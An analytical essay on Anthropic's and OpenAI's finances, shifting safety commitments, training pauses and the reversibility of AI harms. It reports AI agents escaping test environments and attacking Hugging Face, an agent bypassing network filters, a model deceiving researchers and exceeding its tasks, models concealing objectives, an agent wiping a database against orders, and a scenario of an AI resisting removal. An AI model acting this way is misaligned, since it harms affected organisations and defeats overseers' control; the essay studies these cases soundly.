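Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that its growth had slowed and it was losing money again. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026) attributed the loss to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Without that spending, the company would have made a profit but would have had less AI to sell.

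Anthropic is not short of cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. But it has committed to spending about $895 billion on computing, which it can pay for only if its revenue keeps growing very fast.

OpenAI's position is weaker. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. According to The Wall Street Journal, its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

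Both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed confidentially in June, when Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put its value at $965 billion. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26. By November 17 it had filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) but still could not sell the shares. Once a company is listed, its share price reflects investors' reaction to a delayed model within minutes.

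Financial pressure alone doesn't seem to decide how careful a company is. OpenAI had far larger losses than Anthropic, yet it stopped training its best models twice in 2026, while Anthropic said in August that it had no need to pause.

### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a stock market listing, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty might lead some investors to pay less for the stock.

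Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the aim as committing the company to safety while still allowing investors to profit. But the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. He adds that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. So Anthropic's structure allows its founders to give up profit for safety but doesn't specify when they must.

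In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

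Nolan calls these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company seeking a listing. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. They are applying different standards. The disclosures are extraordinary compared with other companies' prospectuses, which warn about competition and the economy. But a few brief mentions of the danger are rather mild given that Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

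For premise 1, the business plan matters more than the warnings. As Mowshowitz reads the plan, Anthropic intends to have AI take over the work of improving AI, and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A company that believes both the warnings and the plan is telling its investors that competition forces it to speed up something that might kill everyone.

### Promises that gave way

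OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, and its founders wrote that they wanted to help humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By March 2019 they had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. They set up a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. In October 2025, OpenAI turned this company into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the directors.

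At each step OpenAI gave up a restraint on profit in exchange for capital, which anyone can check because the company announced each change. It retreated once. In late 2024 it planned to end the non-profit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its October 2025 agreement with them says that directors must consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions. An observer quoted by Fortune (2026) doubts that the terms will last. If the structure kept OpenAI from going public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked for changes.

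This case only partly fits the selection rule, because none of these steps was a decision to skip a particular safety measure. OpenAI changed its structure when that structure got in the way of raising money. It is harder to say whether the change made AI more dangerous, because a purely non-profit OpenAI might not have had the money to build frontier models, and someone else might have built them instead.

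Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy is a cleaner case. In the original policy, published in September 2023, the company promised to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, version 3.0 replaced that promise with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself on. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) cites a report in Time that Anthropic said the new framework "can and will change".

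Keeping the promise had become much more expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion when it made the promise and at $380 billion when it withdrew the promise. Anyone can compare the two versions of the policy, and Anthropic has not restored the old commitment. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company will let outside evaluators in but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

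That position doesn't prove that greed was the motive. Anthropic's leaders may sincerely believe, as Tan suggests, that holding back would only let a less careful rival go first. But if so, no company would have kept a promise to stop alone in a close race.

In early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as evidence that the company took its mission seriously, and said that the policy's commitments had "held up pretty well". That may have been fair at the time, but about a year later the company removed the commitment that would have cost it the most.

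### What Anthropic gave up for safety

In the same talk, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months. This was shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic wasn't sure how safe the model was and didn't want to start a race. Amodei thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences", since Anthropic might otherwise have had ChatGPT's success.

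Only Anthropic knows how close that model was to being a product, and Amodei told the story to an interviewer who had just asked whether the company's mission was all marketing. If the story is accurate, Anthropic gave up a great deal and it had little effect, because OpenAI started the race anyway and Anthropic then joined it. But the delay didn't ruin Anthropic, which was small and had no product at the time.

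Anthropic made the next large sacrifice in April 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's reasoning. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less certain gain in its ability to find them.

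The April restriction may have cost Anthropic less than it seems. R&D World reported that the model was still subsidised in June, so more customers might have meant bigger losses. On June 9, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This looks more like a two-month delay that Anthropic used to build the safeguards than a broken promise, but the April decision is not evidence of a policy of keeping dangerous models off the market.

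Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better documented, because the government imposed the cost and had no wish to flatter the company. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, since those would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, as Nolan recounts, President Trump said that he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply chain risk. The dispute was still going on in October, and Anthropic warns investors that it could lose customers over it however the court cases end.

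Anthropic accepted the loss of its federal business to keep one safety commitment in the same month that it withdrew another. Refusing the Pentagon lost Anthropic some contracts but left it free to keep building better models, whereas a pause would have let its rivals get ahead. Two decisions are too few to be sure, but a company in a race may find it easier to keep principles about how people use its models than principles about how fast it develops them.

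### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At about the same time, OpenAI saw signs that its next model, Astra, might be able to attack well-defended computer systems without human guidance. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that it had responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold.

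OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The only figure it gave was for monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the AI activity being monitored. Unlike the cost of a pause, this expense continues for as long as the monitoring does. According to Fortune (2026), staff who receive an alert must pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

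OpenAI was partly obeying a rule that it had written before the incident. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "critical" level of a dangerous capability, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. The company's leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that oversees the framework, but they seem to have followed the rule here at some expense. This is evidence that voluntary commitments can sometimes bind a company. OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework, so it may not bind in the same way next time.

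The delay to Astra was short. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release. The company launched the model that same week, less than three weeks after announcing the pause.

Then, on September 20, another agent escaped its restrictions. OpenAI had given it a search task with a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and sent questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) concludes that the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. They had helped, however, as OpenAI reported that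 its monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报.

The pause lasted until October 1. ChatGPT and the paid service for developers kept running, so the company lost research time but not income. It also decided not to restart the run in which the escape had happened, abandoning work it had already paid for.

During the pause, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. People expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). In tests, it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A successor, GPT-6.2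 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI already had three other GPT-6 models on sale, so cancelling this one probably lost it some weeks of advantage over its rivals rather than a whole generation of products.

The public has only OpenAI's word for nearly all of this. Outsiders can see that a model didn't appear, but they can't see which training runs stopped or how bad the test results were. The company's account of its incidents may also be incomplete. Kahn reported that the research firm Transluce had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, and that OpenAI had not answered questions about it. Verification has since improved a little. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, announced that Transluce and three other research organisations would examine the company's models and safeguards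 on site.

OpenAI has also turned some of its emergency measures into standing rules. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, although it called the most rigorous version an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November the company had introduced reviews that a model must pass before staff can use it and again before release, and that the stricter requirements were slowing its releases. OpenAI wrote these rules itself and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did with its own.

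### Whether a smaller disaster slowed the race

Tan predicted that an AI accident people survive would not by itself slow developers down. Taken literally, this was wrong. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work before any government had punished it, and it did so again in September after a less serious incident.

Tan's own equations suggest why. The prediction concerns an accident from which both players learn that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. From the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI learned instead that its own systems were less safe than it had thought. In Tan's example, each player has a 0.5 chance of building a safe AGI, and the race begins once the prize exceeds 20. If one player learns that its own chance is only 0.45, it will race only for a prize above 33, or above 44 if the catastrophe would be twice as bad. So a company that discovers it is the more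 dangerous one slows down, and slows down more when a catastrophe would be worse.

But its rival reacts the opposite way, because it now believes it is the safer of the two. Something like this seems to have happened in August. A few days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had had incidents too, in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. 北京商报 reported that it responded by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and pausing inessential training. It didn't stop work on its main models.

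OpenAI may also have paused because some of the harm from the accident fell on OpenAI alone. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of the company's researchers would have left if it hadn't paused. Several senior people had already left, including the head of safety systems. Losing staff is like the penalty in Tan's model that falls only on the leader.

One pause lasted two weeks and the other eleven days, and both companies released stronger models in November. An accident can evidently make one company stop long enough to fix the fault that caused it, which has some value. But there is no sign yet that an accident can slow the whole field for long, so Tan's prediction still holds in that weaker form.

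### Warnings from staff and critics

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at 10%. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger and gave a figure above 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

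David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. The second claim is true, given the pauses, but it doesn't answer Robinson's complaint about culture.

People who give up well-paid jobs to say something probably believe it. They also know things about their employers that outsiders don't, such as which safety work the company dropped to meet a deadline, so their evidence is strongest on premise 1. They have no such advantage in estimating the chance of extinction. Veiga (2026) notes in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that experts have no agreed estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Coxon's 10% is a personal judgement, like everyone else's.

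On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. His advice has a drawback if Freedman is right that OpenAI's managers paused partly because they feared losing careful researchers. Researchers who have already left can no longer put that pressure on managers. Those who stay, however, lend the company their skills and reputations and help it build the models they are worried about. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much influence a particular researcher has.

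In November, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the withdrawn promise to pause. By November 24, more than 1,000 people had signed, from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster. Anthropic had responded to similar criticism in August by saying that its commitment to scaling up safely had not changed. That is hard to reconcile with the change in its written policy, unless the commitment was always to safety in general rather than to the promise to pause.

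The statement's charge about racing is well founded, since Anthropic describes the same plan to its own investors. But a company can fall short of the safety standard that society ought to demand and still be more careful than its competitors. The Pentagon dispute and the Mythos restriction are evidence that Anthropic is sometimes more careful, though OpenAI's pauses are evidence that Anthropic isn't always the more careful company.

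### Whether the warnings are marketing

The technology critic Paris Marx raised a different objection in the news outlet Zeteo in September 2026, arguing that the companies' warnings are marketing. On this view, saying that a product might end the world makes it sound worth paying for. Bloomberg noted that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", and that the company suggested a slowdown in AI development only days after it filed to go public. The suggestion cost Anthropic nothing, because it depended on global competitors agreeing and on some means of enforcement.

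*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that a company's motive for talking about a danger has no bearing on whether the danger exists, and that finding out requires studying the technology. The page adds that researchers with nothing to sell, including Yudkowsky and Soares, were giving the same warnings years before these companies existed. It also argues that the companies often play the danger down. For example, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in 2015, but when he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation and several other concerns without mentioning that threat.

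The reply is right that a self-interested warning can be true, but motive affects how much we should learn from it. If a company would talk about extinction whether or not it saw a real danger, we learn nothing new when it does. Marx's objection is therefore a good reason to give little weight to what chief executives say about extinction, but not a reason to think that extinction is unlikely.

The marketing explanation also works less well for costly acts. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra may have made OpenAI's research sound impressive, but releasing the model would have done that too, and would have brought in money. Marketing doesn't explain why OpenAI published reports of its own agents breaking into government websites either, since such reports are unlikely to win over customers who are worried about security.

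Lobbying is a better test of a company's sincerity than a speech or a blog post, because it shows what the company asks for when a rule might bind it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator critical of the industry, made a familiar complaint in Axios that technology companies often announce one position and pay lobbyists to argue for the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI replied that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require. A company that wants people to believe it will slow down when necessary has little reason to oppose an audit that could confirm this, unless the audit is badly designed or the company expects to fail.

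## Telling harms that can be undone from harms that cannot

A company that skips a safety test takes a much bigger gamble if nobody could repair the damage afterwards. To find out whether a particular harm is irreversible, one has to answer four questions:

1. What do people lose?
2. Who could restore it?
3. How long would that take?
4. Does the harm weaken the people who would have to restore it?

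The size of a harm is a poor guide to whether it is permanent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mention an AI coding agent that wiped a database although its user had told it to change nothing. Engineers can restore such a database within hours if its owner keeps backups. Without backups, the records may be gone for good, even though the loss is tiny by the world's standards. A conventional world war, Bostrom's example, could kill tens of millions of people, but the survivors could rebuild.

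People easily overlook whether a harm stops those who would repair it from doing their jobs. After a flood, the government, builders and banks can usually still do theirs. When the people needed for repairs can't work, a harm can last much longer than its size would suggest. In one scenario that Stix and colleagues discuss, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. An ordinary software fault could do the same damage and be over much sooner, because the administrators could still log in.

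### How bad a loss of control is, and how hard it is to stop

Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. They found 40, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They describe each scenario by its severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt. This gives them three categories:

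- **Deviation** covers minor harms that are easy to stop, such as the deleted database. The category ends at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from the US government's threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control** covers harm that is as severe as possible and permanent. The other four scenarios belong here, and all of them end in human extinction.

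People could eventually contain most of the concrete disasters that researchers have in mind when they write about losing control of AI.

Persistence, however, is different from permanence. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway, which leaves the fallen ones down. A leak of medical records may be over in a second, leaving nothing to interrupt, but nobody can make the records secret again. An AI system that keeps cutting off a city's electricity might take weeks to stop, but engineers could then restore power in a day.

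Stix and colleagues also had no separate measure of persistence, so they used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence. Every scenario on their chart therefore scores equally on both scales, which they consider nearly equivalent for these scenarios. That is true of extinction, but the chart can't show an enormous but brief disaster or a small but endless one. They also leave out the slow loss of human influence because it is too uncertain, so the four scenarios at the top of the chart cover only one kind of existential catastrophe.

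### What 272 experts rated

Readers of surveys can just as easily confuse severity with permanence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The study ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. It covered 24 risks. Experts rated severity only in areas they knew, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each risk.

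For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies add no new safeguards, and once on the assumption that they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures |
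|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. "Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, so this supports premise 2 less strongly than it might seem. The world could recover from a $100 billion loss, which is about a ninth of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend on computing, and it has recovered from disasters that killed far more than a million people.

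Only one of the published examples of catastrophic harm, "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", involves permanence. An expert who thought that AI might centralise power could have been imagining a permanent dictatorship or a monopoly that costs consumers $100 billion, and the answer would not show which. The 18% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of permanent dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their examples may not be equivalent, and that lock-in may belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million.

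Estimates of catastrophic risk depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments counted an event as catastrophic only if it killed around 800 million people, and produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Some of the gap between those estimates and the 21.5% probably comes from who answered, because specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried. But the definitions also differ, so nobody should quote the 21.5% as an answer to the tournaments' question. Humanity might recover even from a disaster that killed 800 million people. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), calls a disaster that affects about a tenth of the world's population catastrophic, not existential, if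 people could eventually recover from it.

The last column of the table is about preventing harms rather than repairing them, and cheap safeguards might prevent a harm that nobody could repair once it happened. One expert commented on repair, writing that the centralisation of power creates "self-reinforcing dynamics that are difficult to reverse" by technical means alone. But the severity scale had no separate rating for reversibility, so we can't tell from the study how many of the other experts would agree.

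### Why irreversibility can make it worth waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why an irreversible choice deserves extra caution. Someone who makes such a choice gives up the chance to change it in light of what they learn later. The value of keeping that chance is the option value Sunstein had in mind, and it matters even to people who don't mind taking risks.

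The following example uses invented numbers. A developer can deploy an AI system now. The system has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case deploying it now produces a gain of 100, and a 20% chance of having a harmful flaw. The flaw causes a loss of 30 if people can switch the system off and repair the damage, and 400 if they can't. The developer could instead wait for tests that reveal whether the flaw exists, but the delay would reduce the gain from a safe system to 90.

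| | Reversible harm (30) | Irreversible harm (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 74 | 0 |
| Wait, learn the truth, deploy only if safe | 72 | 72 |
| Wait, learn nothing, deploy anyway | 66 | −8 |

If the harm is reversible, deploying now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74 and waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72, so the developer should deploy. If the harm is irreversible, deploying now is worth 80 − 80 = 0, so waiting is clearly better, even though the chance of a flaw is the same.

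Recoverable harms can justify waiting too. In this example, waiting is better whenever the flaw would cost more than 40, so a disaster that people could repair at a cost of 200 would justify some delay.

The bottom row shows that if the developer learns nothing while waiting, the delay only shrinks the gain. But the tests don't have to be very good. When harm is irreversible, a test that never gives a false alarm makes waiting worthwhile if it catches more than a tenth of harmful flaws. If it catches half of them, waiting is worth 32.

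Now suppose that a rival may deploy an equally risky system while the developer waits. If that happens, the developer gains nothing and still faces a 20% chance of losing 400, an average loss of 80. If the chance of being overtaken is *r*, waiting is worth 72(1 − *r*) − 80*r*. Deploying now is worth zero, so waiting is better than deploying now only if *r* is below about 47%, or below about 29% with the test that catches only half the flaws. A developer who trusts the tests less should therefore give up waiting at a lower chance of being overtaken. A rule that prevented both from deploying early would restore the full value of waiting to each.

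### When a faster technology calls for more patience

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy and conclude that it should adopt a technology like generative AI gradually. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the industries that have already adopted it can't switch back.

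To illustrate the result, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and an average wait of 20 years before it arrives. The 20% is double the typical estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms. They also assume that if the disaster comes, half of the industries using the technology cannot stop using it, and the yearly damage in each is between one and five times what the technology produces there. With the old technology improving by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

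A more capable technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. It does more damage when people misuse it. And when growth is very fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of the total.

In this model, the only reason to wait is that an industry may be unable to switch back. The formula for when an industry should adopt multiplies the expected loss from a disaster by the chance that the industry can't switch back. If that chance were zero, every industry should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive, however likely the disaster. This follows because the model assumes that industries that can switch back do so instantly, before any damage is done. Real disasters do harm before anyone can react, which is why the reversible flaw in the earlier example still caused a loss of 30.

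The model also assumes that each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, whether or not anyone uses the technology. By the paper's formula, 20 such years would reduce the 20% estimate to about 8%. If people discover AI's dangers mainly by using it, they would learn much less during a pause. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early use may help people learn, and that this could justify trying the technology in a few industries first. But some learning doesn't require a public release. OpenAI was still testing its agents when it discovered that they would attack Hugging Face.

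Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a policy for getting that information. A regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system immediately or must test it under supervision. After a supervised test, the regulator uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the system to everyone or must withdraw it. The regulator keeps that choice as long as the developer can still reach the test system.

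### The deaths that delay would cause

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If a more capable AI model led to a treatment that saved 1,000 lives a month, delaying the model by a year would result in 12,000 preventable deaths.

The model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* leaves out this harm because it represents society as a single household that lives forever. A delayed benefit still reaches that household, but a person who dies of cancer during the delay never receives it. The argument that short delays hardly matter when growth is fast is therefore much weaker for medicine than for most consumer goods.

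Regulation can also discourage inventions that it does not forbid. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential legal change that would have widened manufacturers' liability. Some inventions that companies abandon as a result may never be developed, even if the government later relaxes the rules.

Delay still differs from an existential catastrophe such as extinction because it can be reversed. The deaths it causes are permanent, but if a pause turned out to be unnecessary, governments could end it and the toll would stop rising. A ban that nobody could ever lift, however, could itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

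Governments can also limit the harm from delay by holding back less of the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring a new technology from only its most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen. Similarly, a pause in training more powerful models wouldn't stop hospitals from using the models they have, though it would delay any cure that depends on a better one.

### Lost jobs, market crashes and cyberattacks

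People who lose their jobs to AI lose income, and often skills and status too. Employers can create new jobs, and governments can replace lost income within months if they have the money and the will. Retraining takes years, and some older workers may never find comparable work, which makes the harm permanent for them even though the economy as a whole may recover. Grey and Segerie list mass unemployment among the catastrophes that generally allow eventual recovery.

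That assumes workers keep enough influence to demand help. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that ordinary people have power partly because economies and states need their labour. If AI replaced most of that labour, strikes would no longer hurt employers much, and people who lost their incomes would also lose a way to get them back. Temporary unemployment could then lead to a lasting concentration of power. Counting lost jobs wouldn't show whether this was happening, because a two-year recession could put as many people out of work.

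A stock market crash is easier to judge. If investors decided that AI companies were worth half their current price, trillions of dollars of paper wealth could vanish, but the data centres and the engineers' skills would still exist. Central banks can lend to failing banks within days, and governments can support people who lose their jobs. Recovery might take several years, and some families would never regain their savings. But governments can usually still act after a crash, and a crash in AI shares might give them more time to do so, because developers would have less money for the next model.

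The damage from a cyberattack varies more in whether it can be undone. Companies can restore files from backups and replace broken machines, but they can't bring back a patient who died because a hospital's computers were down. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that in August 2026, signatories of an industry letter predicted more numerous and more complicated AI attacks in the coming months. They also said AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up for years. An attack is most likely to have lasting effects if it simultaneously hits the tools people need for recovery, such as backups, communications and electricity.

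### Secrets that nobody can hide again

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that tests of their unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Each company made its discovery independently. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind those methods, so they were there long before anyone used AI to look for them. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies told the government and are keeping their methods secret.

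Two days earlier, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) had reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The joint statement shows that the government's warnings had more basis than outsiders could tell at the time, although it doesn't announce a practical attack.

The harm to messages that people have yet to send can be undone by replacing the weak algorithms with ones that rest on different mathematics. This takes time because the old algorithms are built into so many devices, some of which nobody can update. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems several years from now but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies must protect their most important systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the type of cryptography,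 and the rest by 2035. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal transition.

A new encryption algorithm can't protect messages that a foreign spy agency has already copied. According to Matishak and Martin, the National Security Agency warned that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available". If they learn to break the old encryption, no company or government can make those messages secret again. The harm is greater for secrets that stay valuable longer, such as an informant's name, which may be dangerous to reveal for a lifetime, than for a credit card number that expires after a few years.

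A flaw in cryptography can also make repairs harder. Computers use digital signatures to check that a software update comes from its maker. If attackers could forge those signatures, they could disguise malicious software as the update that was supposed to fix the problem. The companies haven't named the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't tell how serious this danger is, but the NSA's guidance tells operators of classified and military networks to remove several older methods, including some that developers use to sign software.

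The replacement may not last forever either. In the same week, Anthropic published research that slightly lowered its long-term confidence in the mathematics behind two of the new standards, though it found no practical way to break them. Otto concludes that organisations need to be able to change algorithms quickly, whichever one they use today. That would make the next weakness easier to repair, but anything an adversary had already read would stay exposed.

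These discoveries also show how testing before release can create option value. Because the companies looked for weaknesses early, defenders have time to act, unless someone else finds the same weaknesses first. The companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, so here too the value of waiting depends on what a rival does.

### Models that nobody can recall

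A company that sells access to a model running on its own computers can withdraw the model within minutes. An open-weight model can't be withdrawn, because anyone may download and copy its trained parameters, or weights. The developer can delete the original file, and a court can order websites to remove it, but neither can reach every private copy. Users can also train the safeguards out of their copies. A regulator who wants to follow the plan of Guerreiro and colleagues must therefore insist on testing before the weights are public.

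Releasing an open-weight model is irreversible, but the harm that follows may be reversible. If criminals use the model to find flaws in software, the software's makers can fix them, perhaps with the help of a better model. Once customers install the fixes, the criminals can do less with the model. This defence works well when a fix is quick to make and easy to distribute, but badly for old medical devices and industrial machines that nobody updates.

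Defenders also get some warning, because open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model on December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. When a new closed model turns out to be dangerously good at hacking, defenders can expect roughly half a year before anyone can download something similar. Anthropic similarly gave defenders time by restricting Claude Mythos Preview.

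Half a year is enough time to fix many programs but far too little to replace the cryptography in a government's computers. Open-weight models are further behind than these figures suggest, because the models that found the new weaknesses are unreleased, and a similar benchmark score wouldn't guarantee the same discovery. But only a lag of several years would last until the federal deadlines of 2030 and 2031. If a downloadable model rediscovers the weaknesses before then, no one will be able to recall the model, and the government's only remedy will be to finish the replacement sooner.

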